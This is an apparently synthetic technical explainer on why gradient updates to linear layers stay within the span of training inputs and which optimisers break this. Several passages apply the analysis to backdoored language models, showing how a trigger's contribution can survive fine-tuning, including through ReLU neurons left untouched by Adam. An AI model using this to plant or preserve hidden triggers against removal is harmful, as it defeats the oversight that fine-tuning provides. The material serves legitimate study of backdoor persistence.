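# Why gradient updates to a linear layer stay within the span of its training inputs, and when they do not

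## What does one gradient step change in a linear layer?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Most of the weights in a modern language model are in linear layers, which multiply a vector by a matrix. Developers usually train such a model first on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then on a much smaller, chosen set of examples that shapes how it responds (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and changes them in many small steps, usually with some version of gradient descent.

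Plain gradient descent can change a linear layer's weights only along the directions of the vectors that the layer received during training. If a direction is at right angles to all of those vectors, training does not change the layer's response to it.

How a gradient step changes a linear layer matters for fine-tuning because a model may have hidden behaviour that appears only on unusual inputs. The standard experimental example is a backdoor, a response that someone has trained the model to give when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. The practical question is whether fine-tuning can change such behaviour if the fine-tuning data never activate the internal features behind it. For a whole model, the answer depends on much more than the algebra of one layer, but this section starts with that algebra.

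### A linear layer and its error signal

A linear layer takes in a vector a with d entries and puts out a vector y with m entries:

y = Wa

W is an m × d weight matrix, and the vector a is the layer's input activation. In the first layer, a is the raw input, and in later layers it is the output of the preceding layers. Entry i of the layer's output is the dot product of row i of W with a.

Training also requires a loss L, a single number that grows as the network's final output gets further from the desired one. The gradient of the loss is the table of its derivatives with respect to the weights, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as one weight increases. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight its derivative times a small number η, called the step size or learning rate.

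The output y of a layer in the middle of a network affects the loss L only through the layers above it. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the top down to compute each layer's error signal, a vector δ with entries δᵢ = ∂L/∂yᵢ. If δᵢ is positive, lowering output i slightly would reduce the loss.

Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero. The span of a set of vectors is every vector you can make by scaling and adding them, so one nonzero vector spans a line through the origin, and two vectors that aren't parallel span a plane.

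Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in a table called the embedding. This vector starts the token's residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds its output to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For each token, the attention block computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their transformed vectors to the stream. The feed-forward block multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the output to the stream.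 Before each block, a normalisation step scales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

The matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks are linear layers in the sense above, and in many architectures they hold most of the trainable weights. Embeddings, normalisation gains and biases (constants that some layers add to their output) follow somewhat different rules.

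### The gradient is an outer product

Take a single weight, Wᵢⱼ. It enters the computation in one place only, the sum for output i, where it multiplies aⱼ. Raising the weight by a tiny amount ε therefore raises yᵢ by εaⱼ and leaves the other outputs alone. The loss responds to a change in yᵢ at the rate δᵢ, so

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢaⱼ

Arranged as a matrix, these derivatives form the outer product of the error signal and the activation:

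∂L/∂W = δaᵀ

Row i of the gradient δaᵀ is aᵀ multiplied by the number δᵢ, so every row is a multiple of the same vector. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has nearly 17 million entries, but its gradient for one token depends on only 8,192 numbers, half from the activation a and half from the error signal δ.

The derivation does not depend on the loss or on what sits above the layer, because both enter only through δ. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, start from squared error in a one-layer network and point out that the formula also holds with nonlinear units and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, if δ is calculated accordingly. They obtain the same structure for the convolutional layers of image networks, where small patches of the image take the place of a.

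Suppose a linear layer has two inputs and one output, the input activation is a = (3, 1), the error signal is δ = 1 and the step size is 0.1. The gradient is (3, 1), so the update to the weights is −(0.3, 0.1). The output for a changes by −(0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) = −1. The input u = (1, −3) is orthogonal to a because 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 0. The output for u changes by −(0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 3) = 0, even though both weights changed.

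In practice each step uses a batch of examples, and the gradients add up:

∂L/∂W = Σₜ δₜaₜᵀ

If the loss is an average over the batch, the error signals include the averaging factor, as in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026). In a language model, the index t runs over tokens, so a batch of 16 sequences with 100 tokens each contributes 1,600 outer products. With attention, a token's error signal can also depend on the loss at later positions, but each position still contributes one outer product. Row i of the summed gradient is a linear combination of the activations with coefficients δₜ,ᵢ, so it lies in the span of the activations.

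Bouros and Liavas use this fact to attack federated learning, in which participants keep their data private and send only gradients to a central server. The rows of those gradients are linear combinations of the layer's inputs, so an attacker can search for the private data within a small subspace. In certain settings, this constraint substantially improves the reconstructed images. Without added noise, the attacker can typically also infer the number of examples in the batch from the rank of the gradient matrix (the number of linearly independent rows).

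Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AGZO*, use the same structure to fine-tune language models without backpropagation. Their method makes small changes to the weights, measures how the loss changes, and restricts the weight changes to directions that the activations span. They tested how much of the gradient lies in those directions by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a sentiment dataset and projecting each layer's true gradient onto the leading directions of that layer's activations. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradient and its projection, which is 1 when the projection loses nothing. Using all 750 activation directions necessarily gives a similarity of 1, but ten were typically enough to come close, so the gradients in this experiment lay mostly within a small part of the span.

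### Many steps, and what the proof assumes

The restriction holds over thousands of training steps, even though the error signals differ at each one. Let the training span S be the span of every activation the layer receives during the whole run, and let u be any vector orthogonal to S. Let W₀ be the initial weights and Wₖ the weights after k steps. Then Wₖu = W₀u for every k.

The proof goes by induction. At k = 0 there is nothing to show. Suppose the claim holds after k steps. The next step gives

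Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ − ηₖ Σₜ δₜaₜᵀ

where the sum runs over the current batch. Multiplying both sides by u gives

Wₖ₊₁u = Wₖu − ηₖ Σₜ δₜ(aₜᵀu)

Each aₜ belongs to S, so each product aₜᵀu is zero and the whole sum vanishes. Therefore Wₖ₊₁u = Wₖu = W₀u, which completes the induction. It follows that the total change ΔW satisfies ΔWu = 0 for every u orthogonal to S, so all its rows lie in S, a property called span confinement.

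This argument holds for any values of δ, any labels, any step sizes and any number of steps. For a given set of activations, changing the training targets or making more passes over the data will not alter the layer's response to u.

The result requires training without weight decay, the common practice of shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step, because shrinking W also shrinks Wu. It also requires an optimiser that does not rescale coordinates separately. The widely used Adam does rescale them, and a row that starts out parallel to a will generally point in a different direction once its entries are multiplied by different factors.

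The remaining condition is that the span must include the layer's inputs from every step of training. The first layer's inputs are the data, which don't change. But activations deeper in the network change as the layers below them learn, so the same sentence produces a slightly different a on each pass. Suppose that after the first step of the running example, a change in a lower layer turns the activation from (3, 1) into (3, 1.2). With δ = 1 and step size 0.1 again, the second update is −(0.3, 0.12), and the output on u = (1, −3) changes by +0.06. This is consistent with the theorem, because the two activations together span the whole plane, so u was never orthogonal to the training span. However, someone who measured activations only at the start would have wrongly predicted no change.

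How far activations drift in real fine-tuning has to be measured, but there is some indirect evidence that their main directions are fairly stable. Lin and colleagues recompute the activation directions at every step, whereas *ZO-Act* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes them once from a calibration batch and keeps them fixed. *ZO-Act* still beat earlier backpropagation-free methods on the language models Llama-3-8B and OPT-13B, which suggests that the leading directions from the start of training remain useful later. This is weak evidence about exact orthogonality, because a small new component in the activations would hardly affect those scores but would still end the guarantee for some u.

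If a layer with d inputs has received n activations during training, and n is smaller than d, then at least d − n independent directions are orthogonal to S, the span of those activations. Once the activations include d independent vectors, no direction is orthogonal to S. The weight updates may not span all of S. If the model already fits an example perfectly, the error signal is zero, so the example's activation belongs to S but doesn't change the weights.

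### The input side and the output side

Column j of the outer product δaᵀ is the error signal δ multiplied by the number aⱼ. Every column of the total change ΔW is therefore a combination of error signals, just as every row is a combination of activations.

The error signal determines how a step's effect is divided among the outputs. Suppose the example layer has a second output and the error signal is (1, −1). With a = (3, 1) and step size 0.1, the first row of weights changes by −(0.3, 0.1) and the second by +(0.3, 0.1), so for any input, the step changes the two outputs by equal and opposite amounts. A more realistic example is an unembedding matrix that doesn't share weights with the embedding. Under softmax and cross-entropy, its error signal is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The entries of this difference sum to zero,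 so plain gradient descent on this matrix can redistribute scores across the vocabulary but can't change their average for any given input.

The rows of ΔW, on the input side, determine which inputs get a different response, while the columns, on the output side, determine how the response can differ. For a hidden behaviour with a trigger, the input side is the relevant one, because the trigger acts through the activations it produces. Activations are also easier to examine, because anyone with the model and the data can compute them with a forward pass, without labels or a loss function.

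### From linear regression to network layers

The usual citation for span confinement is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). They wanted to know why networks with more weights than training examples still do well on new data, and they studied linear regression as a simpler case with the same puzzle.

In linear regression the "layer" has a single output, so its weights form one vector w, and its activations are the data points themselves. Put the n data points into the rows of a matrix X and the n target values into a vector z. With more weights than data points, the equation Xw = z generally has infinitely many solutions, and all of them fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent picks one. If it starts from w = 0, every update is a multiple of a data point or a sum of such multiples, so w always has the form Xᵀα for some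 coefficients α. If training also reaches a perfect fit, then XXᵀα = z. When the data points are linearly independent, this has exactly one solution, and the weights are

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹z

This is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest of all the perfect fits. Hardt and Recht (2021) prove this in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. Any other perfect fit equals w + v for some v with Xv = 0. Such a v is orthogonal to every data point, and therefore to w, which lies in their span. By Pythagoras, ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², so w + v is at least as long as w. The argument requires a loss such as squared error, whose derivative is zero only at an exact fit. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) state in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that almost all non-adaptive optimisers end at this solution.

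Fine-tuning starts from nonzero weights, and the running example shows how this changes the solution. The only data point is a = (3, 1), with target 10. From w = 0, gradient descent converges to (3, 1), which fits the target (9 + 1 = 10) and has squared length 10. From w = (1, −3), the direction called u above, it converges to (4, −2), which also fits the target (12 − 2 = 10) but has squared length 20. This second solution is the perfect fit closest to its starting point. It keeps all of the initial u, so the layer's output on u is 10 both before and after training.

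Zhang and colleagues were cautious about how much the minimum-norm property explains. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a version of this solution that uses a kernel (a similarity function) to compare images got 1.2 per cent of test images wrong. A preprocessing step cut the error to 0.6 per cent but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. If a small norm were the reason for good performance, one would expect the norm to fall as the error fell. This result is evidence against that explanation of generalisation, but it does not affect the span argument.

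Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved the course of gradient descent for linear regression by splitting the weights into components along the eigenvectors of XᵀX, the matrix that measures how strongly the data are represented in each direction. Each component learns independently, at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue, so a component with a zero eigenvalue keeps its initial value however long training runs. They call these directions a "frozen subspace". In their view, it has the benefit of limiting overfitting in very large networks but the drawback of preserving the weights' random initial values. A later method, *Minnorm training* (2018), decays the weights in the frozen subspace, which makes the result less sensitive to initialisation.

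For layers inside a deep network, the general statement appears in Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*. They are frank that the mathematics is old and trace it to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964 on the perceptron, an early single-layer classifier. Their contribution is to write it for weight matrices and to use it as a tool for inspecting trained networks. Adding up all the updates gives the trained layer's output on any input x as

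Wx = W₀x − Σₜ ηₜ(aₜᵀx)δₜ

with the sum now running over every activation in the training run. In this form the layer behaves like a store of its training history. Each past activation is a key, each past error signal is the value filed under it, and the dot product of x with a key sets how much of the corresponding value enters the output. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, take the picture literally and build layers that keep every key and value, with a more selective comparison in place of the dot product. Irie and colleagues also note the extreme case: if x is orthogonal to every key, the sum vanishes and the output is W₀x, as if the layer had never been trained.

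## What does the restriction imply for an input unlike the training data?

Most inputs that a fine-tuned layer receives, including unfamiliar ones, lie partly inside the training span S and partly outside it. Any input x splits in exactly one way into

x = s + r

where s lies in S and r is orthogonal to S. Span confinement means that ΔWr = 0, so the change in the layer's response is

ΔWx = ΔWs

The inside part s passes through the trained weights, while the outside part r gets the response that the original weights W₀ gave it.

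In the two-input example, the layer trained on a = (3, 1), and u = (1, −3) was orthogonal to a. The inputs a + u = (4, −2) and a − u = (2, 4) are orthogonal to each other, yet the first gradient step, which changed the weights by −(0.3, 0.1), lowers the output by exactly 1 for both. The step changes the output only through the part of an input inside the span of the training data, and that part is a for both inputs.

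### How much each training example contributes

With a constant step size η, the change in response is

ΔWx = −η Σₜ δₜ(aₜ·x)

This is the formula from Irie and colleagues without the W₀x term, so each training example contributes in proportion to its dot product with x. A negative dot product pushes the output the opposite way. The dot product depends on length as well as direction, so a very large activation can strongly affect an input that it barely resembles. Contributions can also cancel, which means that an input inside S may end up with no net change. (A related formula holds approximately for whole networks, with a more complicated measure of similarity.)

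Text on a different subject from the fine-tuning data is not orthogonal to it in this sense. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 language models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. The averages contained readable traces of the fine-tuning subject. When the researchers scaled up a model's average difference and added it to the model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data.

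These measurements cover whole models, so they don't isolate any one linear layer, but they do show that off-topic inputs can't be assumed orthogonal to the training inputs. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift. Extra data can't shrink the training span, so the added examples probably produced error signals that opposed the shift.

### An unchanged response can be wrong

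If the original weights don't give a useful output on r, gradient descent on other inputs will not change that. Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, prove this for a simple task. The inputs are d mutually orthogonal vectors with entries of +1 and −1, and the correct answer is the entry at one fixed position. After training on k of the d examples, the network has an expected squared error of at least 1 − k/(d − 1), compared with an error of 1 for always answering 0. Training on half the examples therefore removes at most about half of the error.

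The result holds for any architecture whose first layer is fully connected, provided that gradient descent trains that layer from random initial weights with no preferred direction. The unseen inputs are orthogonal to the seen ones, so training does not change the first layer's output on them. A sparse network with a separate chain of two weights for each input entry can reach an error of about (log d)/k on the same kind of problem.

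A pretrained network has an advantage because its original weights may already handle r well. Fine-tuning can still make the final output worse, since it also changes the layers above.

### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out how this happens in a two-layer linear model:

f(x) = vᵀBx

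The matrix B turns the input into k features, and the vector v, called the head, combines them into a single output. Pretraining provides a good B, but the head is new to the task, so it starts at zero or at random values. Fine-tuning trains both B and v, whereas linear probing keeps B fixed and trains only v.

For squared error on one example with input a and target z, the gradient with respect to B is

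2(vᵀBa − z)vaᵀ

This gradient is again an outer product, with error signal δ = 2(vᵀBa − z)v. The features Bu therefore stay fixed for every u orthogonal to the training inputs, while the features of the training inputs change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. It causes errors because all inputs share one head. Training fits the head to the changed features, but the model also applies it to inputs whose features stayed fixed.

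Suppose the true rule is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced the single feature x₁ + x₂, so B = (1, 1) and the correct head is v = 2. The only training input is (1, 0), with target 2. Linear probing finds v = 2, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 increases both v and the first entry of B, b. With very small steps, b² − v² stays at its initial value of 1, and training stops when vb = 2, at roughly b = 1.6 and v = 1.25. The model is then correct on (1, 0), but it outputs 1.25 instead of 2 on (0, 1), because that input's feature is still 1 and v is less than 2.

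 Stopping earlier doesn't help, since v climbs from 0 to 1.25 and never gets closer to 2.

The general theorem gives a lower bound on the error out of distribution, meaning on data from a different source than the training data. It assumes that those data include directions outside S and that the training inputs leave enough directions unused. At every moment of fine-tuning,

√L ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

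L is the expected squared error on out-of-distribution data, and σ measures how much those data use their least-used direction. c is positive when every direction that the pretrained features use lies at least partly outside S. φ measures how far the initial head is from the correct one, w is the true rule as a single vector, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. If ε is large, the right-hand side is negative and the inequality holds trivially.

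The proof uses the link between v and B. The model can do well outside S, where the features are fixed, only if its head is close to the correct one. But by the time the head has moved that far, the features inside S have also changed, and the model makes errors there. In the numerical example, v = 2 would require b ≈ 2.24, and the output on the training input would be about 4.5 instead of 2. The theorem guarantees errors in some directions outside S, and Kumar and colleagues conjecture that errors occur in all such directions.

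One remedy is to train the head alone first and then fine-tune the whole network. If the features are perfect, the trained head already fits the data, so the error signals are zero and fine-tuning does not distort the features.

They tested these predictions on image classifiers with ten distribution shifts. One model trained on sketches and faced photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects, and another trained on satellite images of North America and faced images of Africa and Europe. The average accuracies were:

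| Method | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning was about 2 points better than training the head alone in distribution and 7 points worse out of distribution. Out of distribution, it did better only on the two test sets whose makers had closely copied the original data. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the out-of-distribution data narrowed the gap, but fine-tuning still trailed, at 61.3 per cent against 67.1. Fine-tuning did better when the pretrained features were weaker, which is consistent with the theory.

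Measurements of the features fit the theory less well. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The out-of-distribution features moved less, as predicted, but only 11 per cent less. In the linear model, the features of inputs orthogonal to the training inputs would not have moved at all.

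### Later tests

In later tests, the remedy helped in some settings but not in others. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan repeated the comparison on three image tasks in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023). On the sketch task, fine-tuning scored 45 per cent out of distribution, against 80 per cent for both training the head alone and the two-stage method. On average across the tasks, the two-stage method ranked first for accuracy in and out of distribution, but plain fine-tuning ranked higher on deliberately disturbed images.

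Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found the same advantage in RoBERTa and offered another reason for it. Error signals reach the features through the head, and with a larger head, the same change in the features changes the output more. The model can then fit its data with smaller feature changes. On one dataset, probing increased the size of the head from about 1 to 25. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the head's size rather than its accuracy.

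Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) present the strongest contrary evidence in *Lipsum-FT*. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, and found that features moved at least as much on shifted data as on data like the training set. The two-stage method reduced feature movement but averaged only 46.0 per cent on the shifted DomainNet images, compared with 53.0 per cent for fine-tuning from a head of zeros and 54.7 per cent from a head built from CLIP's text descriptions. They used one learning rate for all methods, whereas Kumar and colleagues tuned it for each, which might explain some of the disagreement. This difference can't explain all of it, because the probed head scored only 47.5 per cent even before fine-tuning. Nam and colleagues suggest that the theory's assumptions of a linear network and orthogonal shifted data don't match practice.

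A probed head can also be a bad starting point when the task needs a feature that pretraining did not supply. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a network that has learned all but one of the features it needs. Probing gives the existing features the wrong weights because they compensate for the missing one, and the two-stage method then fails to reach zero test error. Training the head much faster than the features throughout lets the network learn the new feature while the old ones stay in place. The training inputs in this analysis span the whole input space, so orthogonality does not explain why the old features survive.

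A similar problem occurs in robotics. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, 2025) reports that simple fine-tuning on robot actions degrades the visual representations of a pretrained vision-language model. In *APT* (2026), training the action module beforehand allowed joint fine-tuning to improve how the robot handled new instructions. This result is consistent with the argument for preparing the head first.

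### Sensitivity in unused directions

Frozen weights can also make a network easy to fool. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study a network of m units,

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

whose sign gives the predicted class. They train only the first-layer weights wᵢ, starting from random values. The data lie in a subspace of the d-dimensional input space that leaves ℓ directions unused. Each wᵢ keeps its initial random component in those directions, so the output still responds to them, even though they carry no information about the class.

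The theorem shows that this response is large. At any point in the data subspace, with high probability, the slope of the output in the unused directions is at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

where k is now the number of units with a non-negative input at that point. If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, the slope is at least 0.35, however large d is. An input with 10,000 entries of size about 1 has length 100, but a move of about 3 in the steepest unused direction would change the output by 1 if the slope stayed the same. Outputs near the decision boundary tend to be small, because training slows sharply once the network classifies those points correctly.

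Melamed and colleagues prove separately that a small move can flip the class, because a steep slope alone does not guarantee it. Their proof covers networks with many more unused directions than units. The same direction works for every point in the data subspace, though the required distance varies. They construct this direction by adding the frozen components of the units that push the output toward one class and subtracting those of the units that push it toward the other.

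Smaller initial weights reduce the slope in proportion. L2 regularisation, equivalent to weight decay under gradient descent, multiplies the frozen components by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where λ is its strength. With ηλ = 0.0001, about 37 per cent of each component remains after 10,000 steps. In an experiment on handwritten digits restricted to 32 of 784 dimensions, smaller initial weights made the network harder to fool with perturbations along unused directions but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace.

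Real images only approximately fit the assumption. In the full digit dataset, 153 directions account for 95 per cent of the variation, but the remaining 5 per cent still changes weights that the theorem treats as fixed. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), which studies the same kind of attack, attributes its main differences from this work to the linear subspace, the initialisation and a training regime in which weights change little.

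### Old knowledge and old faults

In a pretrained model, the weights in a frozen direction are no longer random. They may hold knowledge that isn't needed to fit the fine-tuning data, and confining updates to the span preserves that knowledge along with any mistakes. In the earlier regression example, training raised the output on a from 0 to 10 and left the output on u at 10. This is good if 10 is the right answer for u, but if the right answer is 0, the error remains, and no choice of target for a would have corrected it. Weight decay can't separate the two cases, because it shrinks useful and harmful weights by the same factor.

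Suppose a is the activation for an ordinary prompt and u is what a backdoor's trigger phrase adds to it. The prompt with the trigger is a + u, and training raises the layer's output on it from 10 to 20. All of the increase comes from a, and the trigger still contributes 10. Whether the backdoor still works depends on the later layers, which may have changed how they use that contribution, as the head did in the model of Kumar and colleagues.

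## Which optimisers keep weight updates inside the span?

Weight updates stay within the span of the training inputs if every training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. Developers rarely train language models that way. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and the common ones rescale the gradient, either one weight at a time or by multiplying the whole gradient matrix by another matrix. Only some kinds of rescaling preserve the layer's response to a direction u orthogonal to that span.

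### A test for update rules

Let G be the gradient of an m × d weight matrix. Every row of G lies in the training span S, so Gu = 0. An update rule keeps span confinement if it uses only these operations:

- adding gradients from different examples or steps
- multiplying a gradient by a number
- multiplying it on the output side, as PG, by any m × m matrix P
- multiplying it on the input side, as GQ, by a symmetric d × d matrix Q that maps S to itself

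Sums and multiples of vectors in S stay in S, which covers the first two. Each row of PG is a linear combination of the rows of G, so it is also in S. Multiplying by Q turns a row gᵀ into (Qg)ᵀ, and Qg lies in S by assumption. The argument places no other condition on the numbers or matrices, so they can depend on the loss, the step count or past gradients.

The table applies the test to the main optimisers. M stands for momentum, a running sum of gradients.

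| Optimiser | Update, before the learning rate | Stays in the span? |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | G | Yes |
| Momentum | M | Yes |
| Clipping by norm | G times one number | Yes |
| Full-matrix AdaGrad | all entries of G, as one long vector, times one large matrix | Yes |
| Shampoo, K-FAC with damping | PGQ | Yes |
| Muon | (MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M | Yes |
| Sign descent | the sign of each entry of G | No |
| Diagonal AdaGrad, RMSProp, Adam | each entry of G or M divided by its own typical size | No |
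| Adafactor | each entry of G divided by a row factor and a column factor | No |

A "No" means that the optimiser's updates are not guaranteed to stay in the span. They may still do so on particular data, for example if the only activation is (2, 2) and the rescaling turns it into (1, 1).

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is plain gradient descent on random batches. Momentum replaces the gradient G with M, where each step sets M to βM + G with β below 1. If M starts at zero, it is a weighted sum of the gradients from training. If a developer instead starts fine-tuning from a saved pretraining optimiser state, M still contains gradients from the pretraining data, and the first steps can change the weights in directions outside the span of the fine-tuning inputs. With β = 0.9, less than 1 per cent of the old momentum remains after 44 steps.

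Gradient clipping limits the size of a step. When the norm of the whole gradient exceeds a limit, clipping by norm multiplies every entry by the same factor, so the update stays inside the span. Clipping each large entry separately can move the update outside the span, because it scales some entries more than others.

Adaptive step sizes can move weight updates outside the span when weights in the same row of W get different step sizes. Giving each row its own step size keeps updates inside the span, because it only multiplies the gradient by a diagonal matrix on the output side. Zheng and Kwok (2019), in *Blockwise Adaptivity*, gave each block of weights, such as a layer, one step size that depends on its past gradients. They proved that a layer trained this way from zero still reaches the minimum-norm solution, under some assumptions about the layers above it.

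### How Adam leaves the span

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). After correcting both for having started at zero, it changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. On the first step m is the gradient g and √v is its absolute value, so every weight with a non-negligible gradient moves by almost exactly η.

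In the running example, with a step size of 0.1, SGD's first step is −(0.3, 0.1), but Adam's is −(0.1, 0.1). Adam's step changes the layer's output on u = (1, −3) by −0.1 + 0.3 = +0.2, even though the training data has no component along u.

This error does not average out over a longer run. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, analysed sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, on a single example with input x and target y. Starting from zero weights, with step sizes that shrink slowly enough, it converges to

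W = y sign(x)ᵀ / ‖x‖₁

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x. For a = (3, 1) and a target of 10, this gives (2.5, 2.5), while gradient descent gives (3, 1). Both fit the target, but the output on u is −5 under sign descent and 0 under gradient descent.

The same thing happens from pretrained weights. In the earlier example that started from (1, −3), gradient descent ended at (4, −2) and kept the output on u at 10. Sign descent adds equal amounts to both weights until the output on a reaches 10, ending at (3.5, −0.5), where the output on u is 5. If u were the activation that a backdoor's trigger adds, training would have removed half of the trigger's contribution, even though no training example contained the trigger. Whether the output on u rises or falls depends on u's coordinates. With u = (−1, 3) and the same starting output of 10, training on the same example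 would have raised the output to 15.

RMSProp and diagonal AdaGrad also divide each entry of the gradient by a measure of its past size, but they don't average the gradient itself as Adam does. Their first steps also have entries of equal size. Adafactor saves memory by storing one average of squared gradients for each row and one for each column, and estimates each entry's size from the two. Scaling by the row factors keeps the update inside the span, but scaling by the column factors multiplies G by a diagonal matrix on the input side, which generally doesn't map S to itself. When the gradient is a single outer product, the estimate from rows and columns is exact, so Adafactor's first step on one token also has entries of equal size.

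If these scaling factors never changed, there would still be directions orthogonal to every update, but they would generally differ from the directions orthogonal to the training inputs. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues, 2020) shows that gradient descent with a fixed matrix P confines a linear model's weight changes to the span of the vectors Px, where x runs over the training inputs. In the running example, dividing the entries of (3, 1) by 3 and 1 gives (1, 1), so the direction orthogonal to the updates is (1, −1) instead of (1, −3). Adam's factors change during training and differ between the rows of W, so in general no direction is orthogonal to all the updates, apart from the special case below.

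A larger ε brings Adam closer to SGD, because when ε is much larger than √v for every weight, Adam divides all the entries by nearly the same number. Zheng and Kwok mention earlier evidence that an ε around 10⁻³ helped Adam match SGD's performance on new data. At the usual 10⁻⁸, ε matters only for weights with extremely small gradients.

### Coordinates that are always zero

Adam does leave weights unchanged when their input coordinate is zero for every training token. The gradient of weight Wᵢⱼ is δᵢaⱼ, so if aⱼ is always zero, both of Adam's averages stay at zero for every weight in column j, and the column keeps its original values. Unlike the general theorem, this guarantee depends on the choice of coordinates. It covers a direction such as (0, 1) when the second coordinate is always zero, but not a diagonal direction such as (1, −3).

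The case matters for the second matrix of a feed-forward block, because each of its input coordinates is the activation of one neuron. Column j contains the vector that neuron j adds to the residual stream when it is active. Some models use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron can be exactly zero on every fine-tuning token. If only a backdoor's trigger activates such a neuron, fine-tuning with Adam does not change its output vector. The attention matrices and the first feed-forward matrix lack this protection because their inputs are dense vectors, in which hardly any coordinate is always zero.

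Many newer language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU or SiLU, which turn most negative inputs into small nonzero numbers. SGD barely changes the weights that multiply these small activations, but Adam can still change them by a full step. Suppose one neuron's activation is 0.001 on the fine-tuning data and another's is 1, with the same error signals. SGD changes the first neuron's output weights a thousand times less than the second's. Adam's first step changes both by η, unless the gradients are so small that ε dominates.

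### Does it matter which solution the optimiser finds?

Wilson and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which leaving the span ruins the predictions for one class. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, with +1 slightly more common. The first feature equals the label, and the second and third are always 1. Each example also has private features, which are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. A positive example has one private feature and a negative example has five. Only the first feature is useful on new data.

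*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* proves that on this dataset, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam, starting from zero, give the same size to every weight they change. Suppose there are six positive and four negative training examples. Fitting the labels exactly then requires weights of size 1/4. The first three weights are +1/4, and each private feature's weight is 1/4 with the sign of its example's label. A new example's private features were zero throughout training (always-zero coordinates), so their weights are still zero. The output is therefore 3/4 for a new positive example. For a new negative example, whose first feature is −1 instead of 1, the output is −1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = +1/4. The model therefore classifies every new example as positive, and is wrong almost half the time when the classes are nearly balanced.

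With the same ten examples, gradient descent ends with a weight of about 0.76 on the first feature and 0.09 on each of the next two. The trained model outputs about 0.93 for a new positive example and −0.58 for a new negative one, so it classifies both correctly.

The adaptive solution is outside the span. In any linear combination of the training examples, the weight on a private feature equals the coefficient of the example that contains it. The ten coefficients would therefore have size 1/4 and match the labels in sign, which would make the weight on the first feature 10/4 = 2.5, but the adaptive methods give it 1/4.

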